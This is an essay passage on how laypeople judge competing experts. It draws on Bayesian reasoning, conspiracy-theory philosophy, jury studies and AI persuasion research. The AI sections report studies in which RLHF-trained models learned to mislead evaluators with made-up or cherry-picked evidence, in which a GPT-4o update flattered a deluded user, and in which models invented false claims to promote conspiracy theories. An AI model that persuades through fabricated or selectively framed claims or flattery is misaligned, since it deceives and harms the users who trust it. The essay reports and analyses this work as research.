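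But how much she loses depends on whose good opinion she needs. If her work comes from companies that want witnesses like her, the contempt of other toxicologists may do her little harm. Levy notes that campaigners who spread doubt have set up parallel institutions and prizes, so a speaker can lose her reputation in one community and keep it in another. The risk also deters only dishonesty, because a toxicologist who sincerely overrates her own judgment will willingly stake her reputation on it.

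### Persuasion and accuracy

A direct test of Levy's prediction would have trained debaters argue against subject experts in front of laypeople. Research on AI persuasion does not make this comparison, but it measures how persuasive a speaker is separately from how accurate the speaker's claims are.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults chat with language models set up to change their minds on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and the persuasive effect was the difference between their average rating and a control group's. A language model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the chats, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 per cent of the claims accurate,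 but several changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change to the model | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing, at each turn, the reply that a second model predicted would persuade most | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training it to imitate earlier persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
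| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling it to use made-up information instead of only telling it to use information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

The last row suggests that false claims didn't cause the extra persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims a model made was the best predictor of persuasion, and each additional claim predicted about 0.3 points more persuasion. Models seem to make more false claims as a by-product of trying to make more claims. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

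In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They paid each debater for about eight hours of research. The debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. Randomly recruited members of the public moved it by 4.7 points, which fits Levy's view that training and preparation help. But members of the public who had come top in a persuasion tournament moved it by 7.2 points, so years of formal debating added little to natural ability and some practice.

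The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and professional fundraisers by 5.9. In a separate experiment, people could donate from a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. After 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect on political opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

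The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it said. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters they had coached. Across the 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent. Listeners didn't screen out the false claims, and the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up.

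The number of claims a speaker makes is related to knowledge, since someone who knows nothing about a subject can't easily make 37 checkable claims about it, and most of the models' claims were accurate. But a speaker could also make more claims by being less careful, and the listeners did not notice this. The listeners had no opponent like Keller to tell them which claims were false, so these experiments don't show that a false claim would do as well in a debate. They do suggest that a listener is unlikely to catch a false claim that Keller lets pass, and the more claims Moss makes in an hour, the more Keller will have to let pass.

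### Speakers who learn from the listener's approval

A speaker who learned which of her replies impressed laypeople would gradually give more like them, and one common way of training language models works similarly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the reward model rates highly. If the raters can't tell good answers from answers that only look good, the model may learn to produce the second kind.

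Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made models better at convincing people of wrong answers. In one task, models chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for their choice. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge the answer, with access to the story. In one version, they accepted 41 per cent of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65 per cent afterwards, while the model's own accuracy hardly changed. The evaluators' overall error rate rose from 43 to 59 per cent, which is worse than chance. The trained models made up or cherry-picked evidence and gave consistent but untrue arguments. In a programming task, where evaluators had ten minutes, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30 to 48 per cent.

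Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later examined the code for the story task. They found that the software cut the stories so short that in 86 to 88 per cent of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer, and that the reward model never saw the story. Because the model could not learn to answer correctly, it could improve its score only by making its answers more convincing. In one version of the task, they supplied the missing text, switched to a newer model and let it reason step by step. Training then raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

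Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators. They don't dispute the general risk, which they say has already appeared in commercial products. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a case from April 2025 in which an update led GPT-4o to tell a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet that this was "incredibly powerful". In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues argue that their set-up is realistic because human raters with little time can't check long documents either.

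The criticism is convincing for ordinary RLHF, but the flawed set-up represents the listener's position fairly well. The reward model had to judge arguments about a story it had never read, as he has to judge arguments about studies he has never read. It is less clear what the correction shows about him, because Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to the speaker as well as to the judge. When they used the newer model but again withheld the text from both, accuracy stayed close to chance. A fairer test for his case would give the text to the speaker alone.

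### Refusing to be moved

A listener who can't tell good arguments from merely skilful ones could decide not to let arguments he can't answer change his mind. Fantl defends a version of this policy in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*. He calls a counterargument apparently flawless to someone if they have spent significant time with it, find each step compelling, and can't find a mistake. An open-minded person is willing to lose confidence in response to such an argument. Fantl argues that people sometimes know that an apparently flawless argument is misleading, and that they should then not be open-minded towards it. Nobody should start to doubt arithmetic because of a clever proof that 1 = 0. Fantl extends this to controversial questions in politics, religion and science, and in *Precis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* he applies it to arguments that Lee Harvey Oswald acted under orders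 when he killed President Kennedy.

Fantl thinks being an amateur can help someone reasonably keep a belief when they can't find a flaw in an argument against it. Failing to find a flaw is evidence against the belief only to the extent that the person would have found one if it existed. Suppose a toxicologist would spot the mistake in a misleading argument 80 per cent of the time, a novice would spot it 5 per cent of the time, and neither ever sees a mistake in a sound argument. Failing to find a mistake then has a likelihood ratio in favour of the argument being sound of 1/0.2, or 5, for the toxicologist and 1/0.95, or about 1.05, for the novice. If both began 95 per cent confident that the argument's conclusion was false, the toxicologist should drop to 79 per cent, while the novice should stay at about 95 per cent.

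In *Let Me Think About It More*, Ballantyne questions whether being an amateur makes it easier for knowledge to survive in this way. One reason for doubt is that amateurs often have poor grounds for the original belief, too. Fantl requires the belief to have a basis that the person is competent to assess. If Moss produced a statistical argument that the worker's feet were not numb, the worker could reasonably ignore it even if he saw nothing wrong with the statistics. But the listener has no such basis for a view about the solvent, so Fantl's argument doesn't entitle him to ignore Moss.

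In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander of the blog Slate Star Codex recommends a broader refusal to be persuaded by arguments. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's revisionist ancient history and thought it was obviously correct, then thought the same of the rebuttals, and then of the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He escaped this cycle by reading other cranks, who were almost as convincing but contradicted one another. They explained Noah's flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or a meteor strike, and these could not all be true. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history, and he now accepts what professors of archaeology say.

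The test is clever because a novice can use it to measure his own judgment without learning any history. If four incompatible theories all convince him, at least three of them must be false. Alexander reasons correctly that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, he should ignore how convincing they sound and keep his prior belief. But his experience shows only that false theories often convince him. If true ones convince him somewhat more often, an argument's appeal is still some evidence, though weak. He also says that he refuses to admit "even the slightest possibility" that such an argument is right. His reasoning does not support this, because a person who keeps a prior belief of 95 per cent still allows a 5 per cent chance that he is wrong.

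The policy's main drawback is that it blocks correct arguments along with misleading ones. If only three of every hundred strange arguments that a person can't answer are right, refusing them all leads to three mistakes, while accepting them all leads to 97. But the students in Trouche and colleagues' experiments could check the reasoning about the price of the ball themselves, so refusal would only have kept them from correcting their mistakes. Alexander avoids most of this problem by trusting his own reason in most cases and refusing mainly in fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments.

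In those fields, laypeople who refuse to listen depend on somebody else to listen for them. Alexander accepts this, and thinks that people without his defence are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong and persuade others to consider it. Fantl's reasoning suggests that experts should do much of this listening, since their failure to find a flaw is stronger evidence that an argument is sound. If toxicologists stay open to an argument that a supposedly safe solvent damages nerves, laypeople can ignore it until the toxicologists are convinced, though some workers will be harmed in the meantime.

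When the experts disagree, the listener has no settled expert opinion to fall back on. If he starts with even odds and refuses to be moved by either Keller or Moss, he stays at even odds and learns nothing from the exchange. If he starts with a strong opinion, the policy preserves it whether or not it is true. Alexander observes that in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird. If a believer in astrology adopted Alexander's policy, no good argument against it would change his mind.

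## Conspiracy theories that have an answer to everything

Someone who believes that NASA faked the Moon landing may do very well by the standard Goldman's novice uses. She has an immediate reply to every objection, while the engineer arguing with her has never heard of half the oddities she mentions and admits that he can't explain them. A listener who took dialectical superiority as a sign of knowledge would have to conclude that she knows more than he does. Goldman called the sign inconclusive, so a few such cases wouldn't refute him. But if advocates of false theories regularly outperform specialists in debate, the listener needs to know what produces their answers.

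Conspiracy theorists get some of their answers from practice, as Levy's industry advocates do. But they also have ways of replying that require neither practice nor knowledge of the subject.

### Loose ends and cover-ups

The philosopher Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, uses the term *errant data* for reported facts that the accepted account of an event leaves unexplained, or that would contradict it if true. A conspiracy theory can explain both the errant data and everything the accepted account explains. It therefore seems to explain more, which is normally a reason to prefer a theory.

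Keeley replies that even the best possible theory would not fit all the available data, because some of the data are false. Suppose an investigation collects 10,000 details about an event, and 1 per cent of them are mistakes or odd coincidences. The true account will then not fit about 100 of those details, and an advocate of a conspiracy theory needs only a dozen for a book. She also chooses which ones to raise, so she has an explanation ready for each, while the specialist usually does not.

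The other way to answer objections is to appeal to a cover-up. *Conspiracy theories and their epistemology* distinguishes a conspiracy's role in causing an event from its "meta-evidential role", which is to explain why the evidence seems to point elsewhere. Once a theory has conspirators who fake evidence, its advocate can answer any contrary finding by attributing it to them. Keeley observes that believers may even count such findings in the theory's favour, as signs of how badly the authorities want people to accept the official story.

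### The Oklahoma City bombing

On April 19, 1995, a truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. A little over an hour later, a state trooper about sixty miles away stopped Timothy McVeigh for driving without licence plates. A court later convicted him of the bombing and sentenced him to death. Keeley describes a popular alternative theory in which the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (BATF) was watching the bombers and hoped to improve its public image by arresting them at the last moment. According to this theory, the BATF lost track of them and then framed McVeigh, who had helped to build the bomb without knowing the plan.

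Keeley takes many of the errant data from a book by Jim Keith, which raises doubts about the official account without endorsing any particular rival. The exchange below is reconstructed from the claims and replies that Keeley reports.

| Objection | Answer | Who must now be hiding the truth |
|---|---|---|
| McVeigh was armed and driving away from the city. | A guilty man would not have driven without plates, given a motel his real name, or let the trooper walk up to his car. | Some BATF agents and their superiors |
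| The BATF denies that it had any warning. | It would deny it, because it is hiding its own incompetence. | The same people |
| The FBI and other agencies investigated and reported no BATF plot. | They are protecting the BATF. | The FBI and other agencies |
| Reporters compete for scoops, and none has exposed the plot. | Some of them found the evidence and kept quiet. | Parts of the press |

The advocate has answered all four objections. Her first answer uses particular facts that a listener could in principle check, though they don't show much, since guilty people often do foolish things. She could have given the other answers without knowing anything about the bombing. These answers also make the theory harder to believe, because each new group of conspirators adds people who might talk. Keeley finds it implausible that nobody in the BATF's Oklahoma office would have told even a lover or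 a relative.

### What a reply that fits any facts is worth

Suppose an advocate would say in 95 per cent of debates that the FBI is protecting the BATF, whether or not this is true. The likelihood ratio for her reply is then 95/95, or 1, so by Bayes' rule hearing it should not change the listener's confidence in the plot. If a speaker who knows nothing about the bombing can give the reply as easily as one who has studied it for years, the reply is not evidence of knowledge either.

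The reply also fails to answer most of the objection. Suppose the listener initially gives the plot a 10 per cent chance. If there was no plot, the FBI will certainly report none. If there was one, he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the FBI would miss it or hide it. When the FBI reports no plot, his confidence should fall to 3.2 per cent. Suppose he also thinks that a plot the FBI had not exposed would have a 40 per cent chance of escaping the press. When no reporter exposes one, his confidence should fall to 1.3 per cent. The advocate's answers show only that a plot is still possible, which these figures already allow for. For the FBI's report not to count against the plot, she would have to show that the FBI was certain to keep quiet about one, but she claims only that it did.

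Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, contrasts two versions of the claim that the attacks of September 11, 2001, were an inside job. The vague version says only that some group planned the attacks and is hiding the truth. If investigators find no trace of explosives, a believer can reply that they may be lying or that the plotters may have used another method. The specific version says that government officials had nano-thermite, an incendiary material, planted in the steel beams of the Twin Towers. Someone who gives this answer when asked how the towers fell has told her opponents what evidence to look for.

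Suppose planted thermite would leave detectable residue 90 per cent of the time, and investigators would find something similar 5 per cent of the time if nobody had planted any. Finding residue would then favour the claim by a likelihood ratio of 18 and raise a listener's confidence from 10 to 67 per cent. Finding none should lower it from 10 to about 1 per cent. Napolitano notes that too little residue was found. The advocate can still say that the investigators hid it, but she then gives up the prediction that residue would be found, which made her answer worth hearing.

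A theory can also reasonably survive a failed prediction. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. This explained away contrary evidence, but it also let them predict where the planet would be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune there.

### Judging the theory or the believer

Napolitano defines a conspiracy theory by this resistance to evidence. On her account, it is a *self-insulated* belief in a conspiracy, meaning that the believer uses the conspiracy to dismiss any contrary evidence she could normally come across. Napolitano argues that such a belief is always irrational. Evidence can leave a rational person's confidence unchanged only if she is already certain or if the evidence is equally probable whether or not the plot exists. Nobody can rationally be certain of a secret plot. Napolitano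 argues that the second condition can hold for all evidence only if the theory is too vague to predict anything, and a theory that vague is hardly supported by evidence either.

*Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence* by Dentith defines a conspiracy theory as a theory about people working together in secret. On that definition, the accepted account of September 11 is a conspiracy theory too, since members of al-Qaeda planned the attacks in secret. Dentith argues we must judge each theory on its evidence, because the supposed faults of conspiracy theorists are common elsewhere. Historians select their evidence, and any account of a complicated event leaves something out. Governments also spread false information, and Dentith says political operators doctored the British dossier that supposedly justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

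Dentith's most awkward example for critics of conspiracy theories is the death of Kim Jong Nam, half-brother of North Korea's leader, from the nerve agent VX. North Korea's government said he had died of a heart attack and attributed contrary reports to a conspiracy against the country. It thus used a claim of conspiracy to shield the official account from evidence.

Keeley's position lies between these two. He accepts that people investigating a real cover-up should expect misleading evidence, and points out that investigators who insisted on falsifiability might have dropped the Watergate and Iran-Contra inquiries too early. He objects to theories that have long gone unconfirmed, because believing them requires distrusting more and more people and institutions. Eventually a believer would have to distrust the sources she relies on for almost everything else she believes.

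The dispute is partly about what "conspiracy theory" means. Duetz (2022), in *Conspiracy Theories are Not Beliefs*, rejects Napolitano's definition. That definition has an odd result, which Napolitano accepts, that the same explanation can be a conspiracy theory when one person believes it and not when another does. Someone could therefore agree with Napolitano that self-insulated belief is irrational and with Dentith that a theory's content has to be judged on its evidence. Napolitano and Dentith disagree more substantially about how many believers are closed to evidence. Napolitano relies mainly on the common experience of arguing with believers, which shows that they are stubborn but hardly that nothing would change their minds.

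*Genuine Generalism* (2025) defines conspiracy theories as theories undermined by the testimony of epistemic superiors, roughly people better placed to know. That might settle the matter for a listener who knew who these people were, but the listener in the novice/2-expert problem is trying to find that out.

### Telling the replies apart

A listener who doesn't know the subject can still test some replies by asking whether the advocate would have said the same thing if the evidence had come out the other way. For example, if the FBI had accused a few BATF agents, would she have accepted that only those agents were guilty, or said that the FBI was sacrificing them to protect their superiors? He can also count how many people she has added to the plot since the debate began, and ask her what finding would make her give up the theory.

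These tests would sometimes count against someone who was right. Early in the Watergate affair, an accuser who said, correctly, that powerful people were hiding the evidence would have failed the first test. Suppose Keller says that the solvent company falsified the air measurements. She could say this whether or not it was true, but companies do sometimes falsify records. If she adds that the inspector's original log shows higher figures, the listener can ask to see the log. The accusation alone should barely change his opinion of her knowledge, but a false claim about the log should lower it.

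Specific but flawed replies are harder for a layperson to judge. Believers in the demolition theory say that burning jet fuel could not have melted the towers' steel. The claim is true, but it doesn't show that the towers were demolished, because steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point and the towers could fall without any of it melting. A listener who doesn't know this will think the advocate has given the sort of reply he was told to look for. He can more easily recognize that a reply is open to refutation than find out whether it has been refuted.

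An advocate can also mix specific and vague replies. She may say that thermite brought down the towers, then blame an unspecified cover-up when someone mentions the missing residue. A listener can notice the switch if he remembers the earlier answer, but people often forget even the question after hearing a fluent answer.

### When the other side is equally prepared

If believers win arguments partly because specialists haven't prepared for the particular unexplained details they raise, an opponent who knows all those details should do better. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports an experiment in which believers described a conspiracy theory and their evidence for it, and the language model GPT-4 Turbo answered that evidence over three rounds. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated. The conversations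 reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20 per cent, and the reduction was still there two months later. According to *EXPERT REACTION*, from the science news service Scimex, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the model's claims true and none false.

In 2026 the journal *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* about the study. Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data that September. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the reduction is still about 20 per cent. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced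 the results in two experiments of their own.

*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that talking with an AI reduced these beliefs even when people thought the AI was human, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on deference to a machine. Discussing specifics seems to help. PsyPost reports an analysis of data from 28,000 people in which examining a theory's dates, timelines and numbers worked better than encouraging general scepticism. These findings are evidence against the idea that most believers are closed to argument. They also support the suspicion that believers out-argue specialists partly because the specialists are unprepared.

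But an AI can prepare just as thoroughly to argue for a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A language model then argued for or against it, without an opponent. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100. A fact-check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o.

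| Version of GPT-4o | People | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% and 11.8% |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% and 4.5% |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% and 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, arguments for mostly false theories changed people's beliefs about as much as arguments against them. Listeners also rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory. In the first experiment, arguments for the theory averaged 4.11 out of 5 and arguments against it averaged 3.84. But a pooled analysis of all four experiments, restricted to conversations in which the AI followed its instructions, found higher ratings for the AI that argued against the theory. The ratings therefore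 don't consistently favor either side, and listeners relying on their own impression could easily pick the wrong one.

Very large changes of mind were more informative. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. The likelihood ratio is about 2.3, so a shift that large is some evidence that the speaker is on the right side. But most people in both groups moved by less.

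The instruction to be accurate cut the AI's success in promoting theories by roughly two-thirds, partly because in some conversations the model began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64 per cent of the standard version's effect. Costello and colleagues suggest that it misled people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which is also how errant data mislead. A listener who checked each claim separately would have found most of them true.

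In the fourth experiment, the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 each raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other way, and belief fell by 14 points. The models that invented more were not always more persuasive, since Claude raised belief the most with 41 per cent of its claims false, compared with 89 per cent for Gemini.

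After the pro-conspiracy conversations, an AI told people in a second conversation that the first had misled them, and corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, corrections also followed the conversations against the theories, and belief stayed down, which suggests that people weren't simply following whoever spoke last. A listener seems to do much better when someone who knows the subject goes back over the particular claims that persuaded him. An advocate debating an unprepared specialist seldom faces such a correction.

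## Jurors and opposing expert witnesses

A trial offers more chances to correct a speaker than a public argument does. If the worker sues the company that makes the solvent, his lawyer will call Keller as a witness and the company's lawyer will call Moss. Each side usually sees the other's expert report beforehand, and each may challenge the testimony of the other's witness. The listener, now a juror, still knows no toxicology. If he cannot decide whom to believe, he should find for the company, because the worker has the burden of proof.

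### What each stage of a trial shows

A judge usually screens expert witnesses first, out of the jurors' sight. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to help the jury, to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and to apply those methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors for judges to consider, such as whether the science is falsifiable, how often a method gives wrong results, and whether other scientists have reviewed and accepted it. If the judge admits both Keller and Moss, the juror has some evidence that each is minimally competent, which he could not learn from seeing one outargue the other.

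That evidence is weak, because judges are often novices too. Dillon describes a survey of 400 state judges in which 88 per cent called falsifiability a useful guideline but only 6 per cent clearly understood it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera recounts an experiment in which she and a colleague asked judges whether they would admit an expert's study of workplace harassment. Some judges read about a sound study and others about one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group, but the flaws made no difference to their decisions.

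On direct examination, Moss answers questions from the lawyer who called her. The jurors hear her credentials and her argument, and can tell how clearly she explains it, but nobody has challenged what she says yet.

The other side's lawyer raises objections on cross-examination. The lawyer can ask narrow questions and move on before Moss has qualified her answer, so she may seem to leave a point unanswered when she had no chance to answer it. Her own lawyer can return to it afterwards. The objections may also be poor. When Kovera and her colleagues showed lawyers either a sound study or a flawed one, 95 per cent said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony, whichever study they had read. Few planned to question the expert about flaws in the research design, and the lawyers challenged the sound study about as often as the flawed ones.

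Jurors hear one expert answer another only when the other side calls its own witness. Keller normally testifies first, because the worker has to prove his case. Moss testifies later, perhaps after several days, and Keller may then return as a rebuttal witness. Jurors have to remember Keller's point about the vapour until Moss responds to it, and nobody answers the objections of whoever speaks last.

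Some courts, notably in Australia, question the experts together instead, a method called concurrent evidence or "hot-tubbing". The experts usually meet beforehand and write down where they agree and disagree. They then testify side by side, and can comment on each other's answers and question each other. This comes closest to the exchange Goldman imagined, since the juror would see at once whether Keller had a reply about the healthy workmates. The juror could also reason from the list of agreed points. But courts have used the method mainly in trials without juries.

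### When competition is enough

Lawyers often defend this system by saying that two opponents with every reason to expose each other will bring out the truth. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Milgrom and Roberts worked out when this is true for parties who can hide evidence but cannot fake it.

Suppose ten air measurements were taken in the workshop, five of 20 parts per million and five of 80, so the true average is 50. The juror is naive and averages whatever he sees. If Moss shows him only the low figures, the juror believes 20. Keller then gains by showing him the high ones, which raises his estimate to 50. Whenever the juror's estimate is too low, Keller does better by revealing everything, and whenever it is too high, Moss does. Once one of them has revealed everything, the other cannot gain by hiding anything, so the juror ends up at 50 without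 having to be suspicious of either.

A more sophisticated juror might not need Keller. If he knows that there were ten measurements and that Moss wants the average to look low, he can guess that the five she left out are high. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition may be unnecessary when the person deciding is sophisticated and well informed, and that it does not generally suffice when he is neither. *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) summarises the result as showing that competition does suffice for an unsophisticated person if the two sides' interests are opposed enough.

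The example works because both sides have all the measurements, one side or the other gains by correcting any wrong estimate, and the juror knows how to use a measurement when he sees one. But Keller and Moss say much that the juror cannot verify.

### Two informed speakers, one paid to mislead

Boudreau and McCubbins tested what listeners can learn from opposed speakers who are free to lie. They gave college students two-choice maths problems from the SAT, an American university entrance test. The students had 60 seconds per problem. They won 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and neither won nor lost money for a blank. A control group worked alone.

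In the other groups, the experimenter picked two students at random before each problem and showed both of them the correct answer. One earned 50 cents for every listener who got the problem right and lost 50 cents for every listener who got it wrong. The other's payoffs were reversed. With the usual eleven listeners, a speaker who misled all of them could make $5.50. The listeners knew that the two speakers had opposite interests, but not which speaker was on their side. The experimenter read the speakers' answers aloud, so nobody could judge the speakers by their voices.

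Some listeners also read a transcript of the speakers' reasons before answering. The speakers took up to three turns each to give a reason for their answer or respond to the other's. They could write their own reasons or choose from a list of correct and incorrect ones. In other versions, the speakers gave no reasons but paid a penalty for lying, or the experimenter checked their answers and replaced false ones with the truth.

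The table shows Boudreau and McCubbins's estimates of average earnings per problem. They counted a problem as difficult if fewer than half of the students who worked alone got it right. Someone who answered every problem and got 75 per cent right would earn 25 cents on average. A few estimates exceed the 50-cent maximum because they come from a statistical model.

| What listeners received | Easy problems | Difficult problems |
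|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.29 | $0.02 |
| Two competing answers | $0.25 | $0.13 |
| Answers and an exchange of reasons | $0.45 | $0.12 |
| The same, with speakers paying $1 per turn | $0.41 | $0.12 |
| Answers, with a $1 penalty for lying | $0.44 | $0.36 |
| Answers, with a $5 penalty for lying | $0.50 | $0.34 |
| Answers, with a $15 penalty for lying | $0.53 | $0.40 |
| Answers, always checked | $0.45 | $0.38 |
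| Answers, checked half the time | $0.50 | −$0.09 |

On easy problems, the exchange of reasons helped a great deal. Earnings of 45 cents correspond to being right about 95 per cent of the time, if nobody left a problem blank. On difficult problems, hearing the exchange helped no more than hearing only the answers. Hearing only the answers still led to better results than working alone, probably because the speaker paid to mislead did not always lie. In an earlier article on the same experiments, Boudreau and McCubbins found that listeners tended to believe two speakers who agreed, and that they were usually right to do so.

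Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the reasons given on difficult problems were too hard for most listeners to follow, or that the speakers accused each other of lying. Either would be a problem for a juror trying to learn from the exchange itself. The misleader had to defend a wrong answer against someone who knew the right one, and listeners still gained nothing from watching. But they had only a minute, and the list of ready-made bad reasons made bluffing easy.

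The two speakers also had equal knowledge, since both had seen the answer. Keller and Moss may differ in knowledge, and a speaker who doesn't know the answer might give herself away more easily than one who knows it and lies. So the experiment tests whether listeners can tell which side is true from how two informed people argue, and it doesn't show how well they could tell an expert from a bluffer.

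Boudreau and McCubbins also compared students above and below the median maths score. When given only answers, the lower scorers earned 7 cents per problem and the higher scorers 19. When also given reasons, they earned 27 and 34. Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that the exchange closed the gap between the groups, because the remaining 7 cents was not statistically significant. But the gap was also 7 cents among students who worked alone, and the data are compatible with a true gap of up to 22 cents after an exchange. The safer conclusion is that both groups gained a lot. The lower scorers weren't complete novices, since some had scored better than 86 per cent of people who take the test.

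Penalties helped much more on difficult problems. With the largest penalty, $15, a liar would lose at least $9.50, since she could gain at most $5.50 from the listeners, while telling the truth could cost her no more than $5.50. The listeners could therefore trust both speakers without judging what they said. A $1 penalty did nearly as well, which is more surprising. Some of the other results are erratic. When the experimenter checked answers half the time, adding a $1 fine for getting caught raised earnings on difficult problems from −9 cents to 43, but a $2 fine raised them only to 14. The broad contrast between reasons and penalties is therefore more believable than any single figure.

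The penalties worked because the experimenter knew the answers, which a court does not. To convict Moss of perjury, a prosecutor would have to prove that she said something she knew was false, which is difficult when she was giving an opinion about the cause of numb feet. Cross-examination can catch her misquoting a document, but in most of her testimony she risks less than someone who lied in the experiment.

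### Attacking the research or the researcher

Other researchers use mock juries, whose members hear a simulated trial and decide it. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, played a recorded trial to 192 students in 32 juries of six. In the trial, a worker claimed that PCBs at his job had given him colon cancer, and each side's expert relied on a study of rats. One study had a control group, gave the rats realistic doses and had passed peer review. The other lacked all three. The worker's expert presented the better study to half the juries, and the company's expert presented it to the rest.

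In every version, the lawyers attacked both experts over their credentials, their pay and how often they testified for the same side. Half the juries also heard a lawyer expose the flaws in the weaker study. Each juror rated both experts' credibility from 1 to 6, before and after the jury discussed the case.

| Cross-examination | Expert with the better study, before and after discussion | Expert with the weaker study, before and after discussion |
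|---|---|---|
| Credentials and pay only | 4.64 and 4.76 | 4.88 and 4.36 |
| Flaws in the study as well | 4.52 and 5.07 | 4.45 and 3.52 |

Before discussion, the jurors who had heard about the flaws rated the two experts almost the same. After discussion, the ratings differed by about a point and a half. It seems that some jurors understood the objection and explained it to the rest. A juror therefore has an advantage over Goldman's solitary novice, because only one person in the room needs to see why an objection matters.

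The effect on verdicts is less clear. Salerno and colleagues combined each juror's verdict and confidence into a scale from 1 to 22, where 22 meant complete confidence in the side with the better study. Their statistical model estimates that exposing the flaws added about 4 points, but the raw averages after discussion differed by only 1 point, at 17.5 with the flaws exposed and 16.5 without. Only 13 of the 32 juries unanimously chose the side with the better study. The rest chose the other side or failed to agree within half an hour.

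About 80 per cent of the jurors' comments on the experts concerned the content of their testimony, and 14 per cent concerned things like pay and credentials. Juries that spent a larger share of their comments on pay and credentials were somewhat more likely to side with the better study. Salerno and colleagues explain this odd result by suggesting that jurors who already favoured the better study used these simpler points to win over the others. Their explanation may be right, but the result comes from only 32 juries and only just reached statistical significance, and one version of the confidence interval includes the possibility of no effect.

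The students mostly reasoned about control groups and doses, which is closer to Goldman's direct route than to his indirect one. This kind of reasoning helps with some flaws more than others. In her Association for Psychological Science review, Kovera reports that a well-informed cross-examination helped mock jurors notice a missing control group, but did not help them notice that a study failed to measure what it was supposed to or that a psychological test gave inconsistent results. A missing control group is easy to explain, because without untreated rats nobody can say how many would have got cancer anyway, while the other flaws take more background to understand.

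### When the other side calls its own expert

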